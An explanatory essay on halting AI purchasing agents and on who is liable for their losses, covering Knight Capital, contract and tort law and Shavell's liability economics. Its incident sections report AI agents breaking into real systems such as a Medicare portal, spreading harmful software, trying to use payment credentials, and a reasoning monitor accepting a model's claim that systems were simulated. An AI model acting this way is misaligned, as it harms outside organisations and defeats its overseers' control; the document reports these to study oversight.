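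Revocation works only if sellers check for it. A seller who checks only a mandate's signature and expiry time won't learn that the owner has withdrawn it. A short expiry time limits the damage. If a mandate lasts an hour, as in AP2's sample purchase of trainers, it stops working after that hour even if nobody revokes it.

Freezing the card stops the payments but not the agent. If an advertising site bills monthly, the agent can keep ordering ads, and the owner may still owe the money. After a payment has gone through, she can dispute it if it was a card charge, and a bank can sometimes retrieve a transfer. Nobody can reverse a confirmed cryptocurrency transfer, so she would have to ask the recipient to send the money back.

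She also can't revoke credentials she doesn't know about, such as those for an account the agent opened for itself. Anthropic reported that during a security test in 2026, its model Claude Mythos 5 was trying to get a phone number but had no money to pay for one. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and searched for cryptocurrency. It failed to pay, but freezing Anthropic's own accounts would not have stopped it from trying.

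When the owner doesn't know what has gone wrong, she should usually freeze the card first. She can do that without finding the fault, and it also stops any sub-agent from spending on the same card. But if the agent that buys her stock shares the card, the freeze will stop its orders too, which gives her a reason to hesitate.

### How the loss adds up

While an agent keeps spending at a steady rate, the loss is the rate multiplied by the total delay:

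*L* = *r* × (*n* + *d* + *c*)

Here *r* is the amount the agent spends per minute, *n* is the number of minutes before somebody notices, *d* is the time they take to decide what to do, and *c* is the time before the cut-off takes effect.

Say the advertising agent makes six $50 payments a minute, or $300 a minute. The owner is busy with customers and sees the alert after 25 minutes. She spends six minutes checking whether the purchases belong to a campaign she has forgotten, then four minutes finding the right card in her banking app and freezing it. The total delay is 35 minutes, and the loss is $10,500.

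If the freeze had taken effect the moment she decided on it, she would have saved only $1,200. Noticing after five minutes instead of 25 would have saved her $6,000.

A $500 daily cap would have limited the loss to $500. The agent would have reached the cap with its tenth payment, in less than two minutes, while the owner was still serving customers. The bank's software would have declined the eleventh payment without anyone needing to notice a problem. But a daily cap resets, so an agent that nobody checks for 30 days could still lose $15,000. The cap also has to cover every card the agent can use, and it will sometimes block a purchase the owner wants.

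The formula doesn't suit a single large purchase. When the shop's other agent ordered 300 mugs at three in the morning, it committed $4,200 at once. If the supplier starts packing at nine, the owner loses nothing if she reads her messages at eight, but may lose the whole $4,200 if she reads them at ten. A faster stop button would make no difference in either case. She would do better with a rule that holds every order over $1,000 until noon.

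### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Professionals, like the amateur shop owner, can fail to stop their own software before it does harm. Knight Capital was an American broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order-routing software malfunctioned for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out the findings of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

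The software followed fixed rules for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges; it was not an AI agent. In the days before the failure, Knight had installed new code on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. That server still contained an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and some of the morning's orders switched it on. The function could no longer detect when it had completed an order, so it kept sending orders, turning 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades.

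Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The loss averaged roughly $10 million per minute of trading. But Knight still had to close these positions after it stopped the orders, so the total loss also depended on the prices it got later.

Knight was using its own software and losing its own money, so nobody had to trace anything. Its staff also knew the system far better than the shop owner will ever know hers. Several things still kept them from stopping it sooner.

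They missed the early warnings. Starting at 8:01 that morning, almost an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that referred to the fault. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Once trading began, senior staff quickly saw large positions building up in one account. But their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit, raised no automatic alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

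The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. A working limit would probably have blocked new orders within seconds, although orders already on their way to the exchanges could still have gone through.

The staff also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the router. They looked for the cause while it went on trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which switched on the old function there too and made things worse. Suspecting the newest code was reasonable, but anyone with clear instructions to disconnect a malfunctioning router could have done better without knowing how it worked. The router handled at least one percent of US share trading, and disconnecting it would have interrupted genuine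 customer orders. That may help explain why they tried to repair it first.

Knight was able to build automatic stops, because some of another trading group's strategies already shut down automatically when losses passed a limit. It also had a warning the previous October, when one of its desks mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. According to the SEC, Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million for breaking the agency's market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls on the orders they send.

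### Detecting an incident and disclosing it

Knight's staff knew something was wrong while they could still act, but OpenAI and Anthropic discovered in 2026 that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems weeks or months earlier.

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for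 tip-offs from the public, where staff found it a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Anthropic's four incidents occurred during security exercises. The agents were supposed to work in simulations without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected, and they got into real systems. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company started looking on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own models. It identified all three by the next day and published its findings on 30 July. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything.

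The fourth incident happened in January. Anthropic missed it when it searched about 141,000 transcripts in July, and found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as serious, and made the incident public on 9 September, as Infosecurity Magazine reported.

| Incident | From the break-in to detection | From detection to notifying those affected |
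|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | At most 54 days | At least 29 days |
| Anthropic's first three | About three months for the earliest | Three days, with one organisation still out of reach |
| Anthropic's fourth | Six to eight months | Less than six weeks |

Whether a company can stop its agent depends only on how long it takes to detect the problem. Anthropic's agents worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours per run, so someone checking the logs every few hours might have cut several of the runs short. Anthropic had full transcripts but did not examine them closely enough at the time, and it acknowledges that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

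The delay in disclosure matters more to the victim. Services Australia could not fix the weakness in its portal until it knew about it, and someone with worse intentions could have found it in the meantime. Hashim (2026), in *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI's Australia incident*, considers the late disclosure more worrying than the breach. The criticism is reasonable, since OpenAI could have sent its email at least four weeks earlier. OpenAI apologized for both the access and its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). But even an email sent on the day OpenAI discovered the breach would have come too late to stop the agent.

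One of Anthropic's agents stopped by itself when it concluded that the systems it had entered were real. When Anthropic reran the episode from various points, the same model usually continued, so its decision to stop may have been luck. In another incident, an agent uploaded harmful software to a public site. The site's automatic security removed the software after about an hour, but by then 15 systems had run it.

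These agents were working without their usual safeguards on tasks that involved breaking into systems, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A purchasing agent is much less likely to attack anyone, but its mistakes can also go unnoticed because nobody is reading the log.

### Where stopping works

Many of an agent's mistakes don't require a fast response, because they cost little or the principal can undo them. The man whose agent bought him a second snowboard could sell it. If the advertising site refunded 80 percent of the shop owner's purchases because the advertisements had not yet run, her loss would fall from $10,500 to $2,100. For purchases as small as a $14 mug, the supervision needed to stop every mistake instantly would cost more than the mistakes themselves.

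DXRG, the company behind the trading experiment DX Terminal Pro, took a similar view in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It suggested that checking afterwards may be enough for low-risk uses, while large or irreversible actions need limits or approval beforehand. That is sensible, but someone has to decide in advance which actions belong in which group, and purchases that are harmless individually, like the advertising agent's $50 payments, can become expensive when repeated.

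Stopping an agent is easiest when it can act in only one place. In DX Terminal Pro, an owner who pressed pause had little left to deal with, because the agent traded from a single account and had no suppliers to order from or cards to use elsewhere.

DXRG reports that the pause button and the owners' other controls worked for thousands of accounts holding real money, but it does not report how quickly they took effect or how often owners used them in time. An owner still had to notice the problem. During the rush into FEET, an agent could buy the token and the price could fall before its owner looked at her phone. Pausing the agent would then prevent further purchases, but she would have to sell the tokens at whatever price she could get.

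Automatic monitors can help a principal notice a problem sooner. In Anthropic's tests, its new live monitors reliably blocked the behaviour seen in its incidents. The automated check in Claude Code would have stopped two of the three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated. Anthropic ran these tests itself and already knew what kind of behaviour to look for, so monitors may do worse with new kinds of mistake.

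DXRG's list of minimum controls for agents that handle money includes independent monitoring, a way to revoke credentials, a way to cancel orders and a "tested kill switch". Before restarting an agent, DXRG also recommends comparing its records with the trading venue's, testing the repaired system and authorising it again. Knight had a limit that nobody had connected to its orders. A simple test could have revealed this fault.

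The shop owner could run her own test by telling her agent to order ten pencils, one every minute, and having a friend freeze the card or pause the software after the third order without warning her. She would learn how long she takes to notice, whether the remaining orders stop, and whether any pencils arrive from orders she thought were cancelled.

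## Who is legally liable when no one was supervising the agent?

If pencils arrive from an order the owner thought she had cancelled, she may still have to pay for them. Contract law governs whether she and the supplier made a deal. Tort law covers harm to people who made no deal with her, such as a rival shop whose products her agent lies about. Whether anyone was paying attention matters much less in contract law than in tort law.

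### Deals that nobody read

The main American statute on contracts made by software is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model text from 1999. The District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Section 14, which appears in West Virginia's code under the title *Automated transaction*, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did or agreed to.

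The act's drafters thought of software as a tool whose user is responsible for what it does. In their view, the intention to make a contract comes from setting up and using the software. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the kitchenware shop, a computer sends a purchase order when stock runs low, and the order counts as an act of the computer's owner. The drafters expected that software might one day learn from experience and act in ways nobody had programmed, but they left that problem to the courts.

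Section 14 rules out only the objection that no human looked at the deal. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and whether fraud or a mistake undoes them. The federal E-SIGN Act has a similar rule, but it applies only when the software's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024) deals more directly with attribution, meaning whose action it legally is when an automated system acts. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model laws take effect only where a country enacts them. Under article 7, the two sides to a contract can agree on a procedure for attributing an action. Otherwise the action belongs to whoever uses the system to carry it out, and they cannot disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL's guide explains that the law covers AI systems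 and does not itself require human oversight. The drafters deliberately avoided the word "autonomous" because it might suggest that the software has a will of its own.

The system's user is easy to identify in the kitchenware shop, but harder to identify when the cookware buyer pays an acquaintance to front for his agent. The law on human agents offers a possible answer. Desai and Riedl explain in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that someone who makes a contract without revealing that they are acting for somebody else becomes a party to it, alongside the hidden principal. If a court reasoned the same way here, the supplier could sue both the acquaintance and the buyer, provided it could find the buyer.

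The shop owner who wanted 25 mugs and got 300 probably has a binding contract, because the order was within the mandate she had signed. The American act's special rule for slips doesn't help her, because it covers only errors a person makes when dealing with the other side's software. For example, someone who types 1,000 instead of 100 into a seller's automated website, and gets no chance to correct it, can escape the order by promptly telling the seller and returning the goods unused. The shop owner's own software made the error, so she has to rely on the general law of mistake.

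Under that law, a court may release her if the supplier caused the mistake or had reason to know of it. She has an argument because the supplier sells single mugs and cases under the same title. The supplier would answer that the codes differ and that she approved one of them.

Even if she loses, she may not owe the full $4,200. If she refuses the order before it ships, the supplier can generally recover its loss under American sales law. A supplier that resells the mugs for $3,900 has lost $300 plus expenses, but one with plenty of stock might instead claim the profit it lost on the sale.

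### Whose knowledge counts

When a court asks whether a supplier knew about a mistake, it assumes that someone at the supplier was thinking about the order. But in *Quoine v B2C2*, software acted on both sides.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, and B2C2 traded on it by algorithm. In April 2017, a fault cut Quoine's platform off from outside market prices. B2C2's software then sold ether at around ten bitcoin each, about 250 times the going rate. Its programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the software lacked market data. The buyers were customers whose positions the platform was automatically closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

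Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake (Singapore Court of Appeal, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, 2020), a doctrine that can undo a contract when one side is mistaken and the other knows it. A majority of four judges rejected the defence and held Quoine liable for reversing the trades (Fountain Court Chambers, *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal*, 2020).

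RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the majority looked to the programmer's knowledge because an algorithm works within the limits its programmer sets. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading* says the court asked whether the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken party would ever accept the offer, and acted to take advantage of that. The court considered what he knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. B2C2 won because he had chosen the price as a safeguard. Lord Mance dissented. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and his answer was that something had gone badly wrong.

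The majority's approach depends on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same output, but a language model can give different answers to the same request. Suppose a supplier's software offers $14 mugs for 14 cents and the shop's agent immediately buys 10,000 of them. The model's developer, the operator and the sleeping owner all didn't know about the price. But the agent's log might contain the sentence "This price appears to be an error, so I will buy the maximum." The ruling in *Quoine* does not establish whether that would count as knowledge, or whose knowledge it would be.

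The UN model law has an optional article for such cases. When a party's system takes an action that party could not reasonably have expected, the other party can't rely on the action if it knew or should have known this. The article would probably free the supplier from having to sell mugs at 14 cents. It would help the shop owner less, because an order for 300 mugs looks odd only to a supplier who knows how few she usually buys.

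### Payments by someone the customer let in

Even if a purchase was a mistake, the bank may not have to refund it. In the United States, Regulation E protects consumers against unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. Under the official commentary, a customer who gives someone access to an account, such as a family member or co-worker, is fully liable if that person spends more than the customer allowed. This liability lasts until the customer tells the bank that the person no longer has permission. If the same rule covers agents, a family whose agent books flights for the wrong weekend with their debit card can't recover the money from the bank as an unauthorised payment. Even if they told the agent to stop, they would remain liable for its later purchases until they told the bank.

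Under federal law, credit card customers owe at most $50 for unauthorised use. Use is authorised if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority, which means that they had permission or the cardholder made it look as though they did. The shop owner's advertising agent charged $10,500 to her credit card, but she had given it the card to buy advertisements, so the $50 limit probably would not apply. Her shop's bank account has even less protection, because Regulation E covers only accounts held mainly for personal or household purposes.

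Both rules concern spending by another person, and software isn't a person. A bank could treat the company operating the agent as the person she gave access to, or treat the agent as her own tool and the payment as hers. She would probably bear the loss either way.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. Regulation E protects a customer when a thief obtains her card or login by fraud. A thief who plants instructions on a web page never obtains the login, because the agent uses it for him. The customer could argue that the thief made the payment, while the bank could argue that she gave the agent access and it exceeded its instructions.

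### What control does in agency law

In American law, an agent is by definition subject to the principal's control. Desai and Riedl quote an official comment that the principal must be able to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the relationship. These abilities are close to understanding, directing and stopping the agent. But the legal test is whether the principal has the right to do these things, and an employer who never checks on an employee still has that right, as does the shop owner who ignores her alerts.

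The control requirement separates people who act for a principal from people who do business with one. The amount of control also affects how far liability extends. An employer controls how employees do their work and is generally liable for wrongs they commit on the job, including some the employer has forbidden. A customer who hires an independent courier has less say over the driving and usually isn't liable for the courier's accidents.

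If courts applied this directly to AI, they could reward neglect. Kolt quotes a warning that operators "could avoid liability by failing to control the AI programs they operate". Kolt would instead base liability on who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. The relevant factors include who had access to safety tests, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who has the money and expertise.

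By this standard, the company behind the shop's purchasing software would often bear more of the liability than the owner, because it can correct the confusion between mugs and cases for every customer at once. The owner would still bear some, because she could have set a $400 limit. The two parts of the standard can also conflict. A small operator may be best placed to fix a fault while a large model developer is best placed to pay for it, and Kolt doesn't give a formula for weighing the two.

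Desai and Riedl think lawyers should use agency law only as an analogy. Software can't agree to be anyone's agent and has no fear of being sued. Treating it like a human agent could also encourage companies to blame it for their own actions. Desai and Riedl would rely first on technical limits, such as the interfaces sellers use to decide what an agent may do, and on training agents to avoid conflicts of interest. They also suggest that an agent explain its plan before doing anything irreversible.

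Desai and Riedl disagree with Kolt less than it seems, because Kolt does not propose applying agency law directly either. Kolt uses it to design new liability rules, while Desai and Riedl use it to design better software. Technical limits can prevent losses that a lawsuit only compensates, but somebody still has to pay for the losses when those limits fail.

Desai and Riedl also make a good case for the contract rules. Agency law protects the people who deal with agents as well as the principals who use them. If principals could keep their agents' good bargains and disown the bad ones, nobody would want to trade with an agent. The shop owner benefits from this protection too, because without it the supplier might refuse her agent's orders.

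### Four ways to sue over harm

Suppose the shop owner tells her advertising agent to win customers from a rival. The agent runs advertisements falsely claiming that the rival's pans shed lead, and the rival loses $30,000 in sales. The owner never saw the advertisements.

The rival might claim that the owner is vicariously liable, as an employer would be for a salesman who told the same lie. Under the agency rules that Kolt cites, a principal is liable for a wrong that falls within the agent's actual authority, or that the principal ratifies, meaning accepts afterwards. The owner didn't authorise lies, but if she discovers the advertisements and leaves them up because sales are good, she may have ratified them. The rival's larger difficulty is that vicarious liability normally requires someone else to have committed a wrong, and software can't commit one because it isn't a legal person. A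 court could avoid this problem by treating the agent as the owner's tool and the advertisements as her own.

A negligence claim avoids the problem because it concerns her own conduct. A principal can be liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising an agent. The rival's main evidence would be the months in which she never checked on her agents, even though that absence might weaken a claim based on control.

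She could reply that nobody could have foreseen an advertisement about lead. Negligence generally covers only foreseeable harm, and Kolt questions whether that limit suits software as unpredictable as an AI agent. But foreseeability may not be hard for the rival to prove, because the rival wouldn't have to show that she could have predicted the exact words. Language models are known for making things up, so a false claim about a competitor is a fairly predictable mistake.

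The standard of reasonable care will change as agents improve. Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that users must take reasonable steps to check what a model writes, but they expect some future models to be reliable enough to trust. If an agent lies in one advertisement in a million, a careful owner might reasonably stop checking, and a rival harmed by that lie would then have no negligence claim against the owner. Negligence law may therefore protect victims least when agents are reliable enough that nobody supervises them.

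Strict liability would fill that gap, but it applies only to certain activities, such as blasting, and to selling defective products, not to placing advertisements. Her purchasing agent could still expose her to strict liability by stocking a kettle with a faulty switch. If the kettle set fire to a customer's kitchen, many American states would hold the shop liable however careful it had been, and regardless of whether she or the agent chose the kettle.

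Finally, the rival could sue the company that made or operates the agent, claiming that the software is a defective product. Courts often judge a design by comparing its risks with the cost of a safer alternative, which here might be a filter that blocks unsupported claims about competitors. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, but in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's death. The rival would have a harder time, because product liability law usually doesn't cover purely financial losses.

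| Type of claim | Main thing the rival or customer must show | Effect of the owner's absence |
|---|---|---|
| Vicarious liability | The agent's act counts as a wrong committed for the owner | Little, if the court looks at her right to control the agent; it may help her if the court looks at actual control |
| Negligence | She took less care than a reasonable owner, and the harm was foreseeable | Usually hurts her |
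| Strict liability | Her activity or product falls under a strict rule and caused the harm | None |
| Product liability against the software company | The software is a product, and a defect in it caused the harm | Little, though the company may blame her for part of the loss |

These claims can overlap. Gervais and Nay would let courts attribute an agent's conduct to its developer, its user or the companies in between, according to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their work. In *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), they argue that this achieves the aims of proposals to give AI legal personality without making the software a legal person.

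Some wrongs also require a particular state of mind. For example, an American politician who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. If an agent invents the statement and the agent's owner never reads it, there may be no human with that state of mind. Ayres and Balkin propose judging the people who design and use AI by whether they took reasonable care. They also say that using software instead of a human should not reduce the care anyone owes.

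Ayres and Balkin's proposal goes further than equal treatment. Where a human speaker would be liable only for a knowing or reckless falsehood, someone whose AI produced the falsehood could be liable for carelessness. They argue that requiring a guilty mind protects human freedom, and software has no freedom to protect. But the agent's owner does, and she may stop using it to write about public figures if a careless setting could get her sued. That seems a more serious loss in political debate than in advertising.

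### "The agent did it by itself"

Air Canada tried something like this defence in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). After a relative died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The British Columbia tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees.

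The case is well known, but it was a small claim and does not bind other courts. The chatbot only gave information on the airline's own website, so the tribunal did not have to decide who is liable when one company's agent, running on another company's model, buys something from a third company.

Under California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm cannot defend themselves by saying that the AI caused it autonomously. They can still present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and other people's share of the fault.

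The statute therefore removes one defense but doesn't make anyone automatically liable. If the rival sued in California, the shop owner could not argue that she isn't liable because the agent wrote the advertisements on its own. She could still argue that nobody could have foreseen them. These arguments may be hard to tell apart in practice, since the agent's independence is a large part of what made its conduct hard to foresee. Courts will have to decide how far a foreseeability defense can rely on that independence.

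The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents show that liability for unsupervised agents remains unsettled. Stan (2026) writes in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* that "nobody is quite sure" who answers for an agent that attacks a company without instructions. The outcome of a case would be uncertain, but a victim could sue the AI company for negligence, for instance for connecting a test system to the internet by mistake. A criminal case would be harder, because the main American hacking law requires intentional access, and the company may not have intended it.

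### Control after the sale

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can presume some of what the person has to prove when the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove.

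A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. The directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update that was within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control in this sense if it makes or authorises changes to the product, or can supply updates. A company therefore keeps control of an agent for as long as it can supply updates, even if it never monitors what the agent does.

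This kind of control is only the power to repair. But basing responsibility on it places that responsibility on a party that can fix the fault, which the person named on a bank account may not be able to do. This approach is close to the first half of Kolt's standard.

The directive would do little for the kitchenware shop. People can claim under it for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses or for property used only for business. It doesn't cover the unwanted mugs or the rival's lost sales. A family could claim if a defective household agent turned off the heating in January and the pipes burst.

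The directive also exempts free, open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. That might protect the volunteers behind a program like OpenClaw, which ran the agent MJ Rathbun, though not a company that builds such a program into a product it sells.

### Is it fair to make her pay?

In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that it can be unjust to hold anyone responsible for a machine that learns. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they know enough about it and have enough control over it. When a machine changes its behaviour as it learns from experience, neither its manufacturer nor its user can fully predict what it will do. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is properly responsible for some of the harm they cause.

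The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish raises the opposite worry, that somebody will be blamed whether or not they deserve it. Her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots lost control. Much of the public blame fell on the pilots, but Elish argues that the automation had left them little practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them in a confusing emergency.

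The shop owner could easily be in the same position. In Anthropic's experiment on approval requests, paid testers caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands. If courts treat every approval as proof that a human was in charge, a software company could add approval screens that shift the blame to its customers and prevent few mistakes. It would be fairer for courts to ask what the screen showed the owner and how long she had to read it.

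One argument for holding her liable is that she benefits from the agent, which saves her hours of ordering and advertising every week and earns money that she keeps. It would be odd for her to keep the profits from the advertisements about lead while the rival bears the losses. But the software company and the model developer profit too, so this is equally a reason to make them contribute.

She also created the risk by choosing to let software advertise for her, whereas the rival had no say in it. This argument is strong when the person harmed is a bystander like the rival, but weaker for the mug supplier, which chose to take orders from software because it was convenient.

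The third argument is about insurance. Suppose 10,000 shops use the same agent, and each has a one in 1,000 chance per year of causing a $30,000 loss, for an expected loss of $30 per shop. A single loss could ruin a small shop, but the software company could cover all the losses by charging each customer about $30 more a year. The rival would find it much harder to insure against lies by other people's software. This is a reason to make someone other than the victim pay, and often the software company rather than the shop owner.

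Matthias's objection is strongest when a court finds that the owner did wrong. Strict liability requires no such finding, so a court can make her pay for the damage from the faulty kettle while accepting that she was careful. The customer is compensated for the kitchen, though the moral gap Matthias described remains. Elish's objection is harder to answer, because paying is a burden even without blame, and the person who pays may still be the one with the least control.

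The arguments for liability are convincing reasons to let the rival recover from the owner, but not to make the owner bear the whole loss in the end. If the software company caused the problem, she should be able to recover from the company in turn. Desai and Riedl suggest that legislators could protect software companies that pass rigorous tests. This would reward careful design, but it could also leave the owner with nobody to share the cost when well-tested software goes wrong.

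Her contract with the software company may already have the same effect. Business software contracts often limit the company's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. If she pays $30 a month, she could recover at most $360 of the $4,200 she spent on mugs.

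## Does liability change anything when the principal cannot control the agent?

If the shop owner expects to pay for her agents' mistakes and to recover little from the software company, she has a reason to use the agents more carefully or to stop using them. Economists who study accident law call these her level of care and her level of activity. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, showed in 1980 that a liability rule can lead people to take the right amount of care but still do too much of something dangerous. A principal who cannot control an agent can achieve little by taking care, so liability can mainly affect whether she uses one at all.

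### An agent with a 1 percent risk

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) covers both decisions in one model. An activity has a chance *p* of causing harm *h*, and spending *x* on care lowers that chance. For society as a whole, the right amount of care is whatever makes this sum smallest:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

The total cost of a risky activity is the cost of care plus the average harm. If the lowest possible total is more than the activity is worth, nobody should do it. Strict liability makes the person who creates the risk bear that total cost, as long as she can pay for the harm and the victim can find her.

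Suppose the shop's advertising agent earns the owner $1,000 a year and has a 1 percent chance each year of publishing a lie that costs a rival $200,000. Suppose also that the owner is strictly liable for such lies, which she generally would not be under current law. Her expected liability is then $2,000 a year. She can take care by reading the advertisements before they run, which would take $500 worth of her time each year.

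If the agent writes one advertisement a week, reading each one might cut the chance of a harmful lie to 0.2 percent. The principal would spend $500 on reading, but her expected liability would fall by $1,600, to $400. She would keep the agent and come out $100 ahead.

Now suppose the agent writes a different advertisement for every visitor to a website. She can read only a small sample, which lowers the chance of harm to just 0.9 percent. Taking this care would cost her $500 and save her $200, so she doesn't take it. She can then expect to pay $2,000 a year in damages, while the agent earns her $1,000, so she gives it up. This is also the best result overall, because the agent does more harm than good.

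She will decide differently if she has only $20,000 to lose, or if victims trace only 40 percent of such lies to the person responsible.

| The owner's situation | Expected liability without care | What $500 of care saves her | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pay, and care works | $2,000 | $1,600 | Keeps the agent and takes care |
| Can pay, but can't see what the agent does | $2,000 | $200 | Gives up the agent |
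| Has only $20,000, and can't see what the agent does | $200 | $20 | Keeps the agent and takes no care |
| Can pay and can't see what the agent does, but victims trace only 40 percent of harms | $800 | $80 | Keeps the agent and takes no care |

The owner with $20,000 comes out $800 ahead each year, while her rival loses an average of $1,800 a year that nobody will repay.

Once victims can trace more than half of the harms, the solvent owner's expected liability exceeds the $1,000 she earns from the agent, so she gives up the agent. But even perfect tracing would not make her read the advertisements, because reading them would still achieve too little.

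She also has to know how large the risk is. If she believes the chance of a harmful lie is one in 10,000, she will expect to pay $20 a year and keep the agent, even if she is rich and traceable. Traceability can therefore discourage people from using a dangerous agent they can't control, but only if they can pay for the harm and have a fair idea of how likely it is.

### When the principal cannot pay

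Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if she has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 treats a $100,000 accident the same as a $30,000 one, because she loses everything either way. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in damage, because it can't lose more than its $100 million.

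In the advertising example, an owner who can't see what her agent does will give it up only if she has more than $100,000, because below that, 1 percent of everything she owns is less than the $1,000 the agent earns her.

Liability can fail to make an owner careful even when she has enough control over the agent to prevent most of the harm. Suppose that reading the advertisements costs $500 and would cut the risk to 0.2 percent. An owner with $20,000 would not read them, because doing so would save her only $160 on average. She would need more than $62,500 before the $500 was worth spending.

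Failure to trace the owner and her inability to pay both reduce what she can expect to lose. *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, 2005) argues that they usually affect precautions differently, for example when a precaution makes the harm smaller instead of less likely. Suppose a limit on how many people see each advertisement would cut the damage from $200,000 to $50,000. An owner whom victims can trace 40 percent of the time has a reason to set the limit, because it reduces what she might pay. An owner with only $20,000 does not, because she would lose all of it either way. Such limits are among the few precautions that work without watching the agent, but people with little money have little reason to use them.

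Shavell finds that negligence gives people with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because someone who takes proper care is not liable. When reading the advertisements works, an owner needs only $50,000 in assets for reading them to be worth her while under negligence, compared with $62,500 under strict liability. But negligence works much worse with an agent she can't see. A court that compares costs and benefits would not expect her to spend $500 to prevent $200 of harm, so it would not find her careless for failing to read the advertisements. She could run the agent, pay nothing and leave her rival to bear the $2,000 a year. To prevent this, a court would have to decide that using such an agent at all was careless.

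### Do people respond to the threat of a lawsuit?

The model assumes that people weigh the risk of a lawsuit against what they stand to gain. Cardi, Penfield and Yoon (2012), in *Does Tort Law Deter Individuals?*, tested this by asking more than 700 first-year law students how likely they would be to do various risky things. The students read the same stories, but the researchers randomly assigned them different legal rules. The threat of criminal punishment made them much less willing to take the risks, but the threat of having to pay damages made no clear difference.

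Students who read the stories said whether they would do something risky at all, as well as how carefully they would do it. The result therefore casts doubt on the main effect that liability could have on a principal who cannot control the agent.

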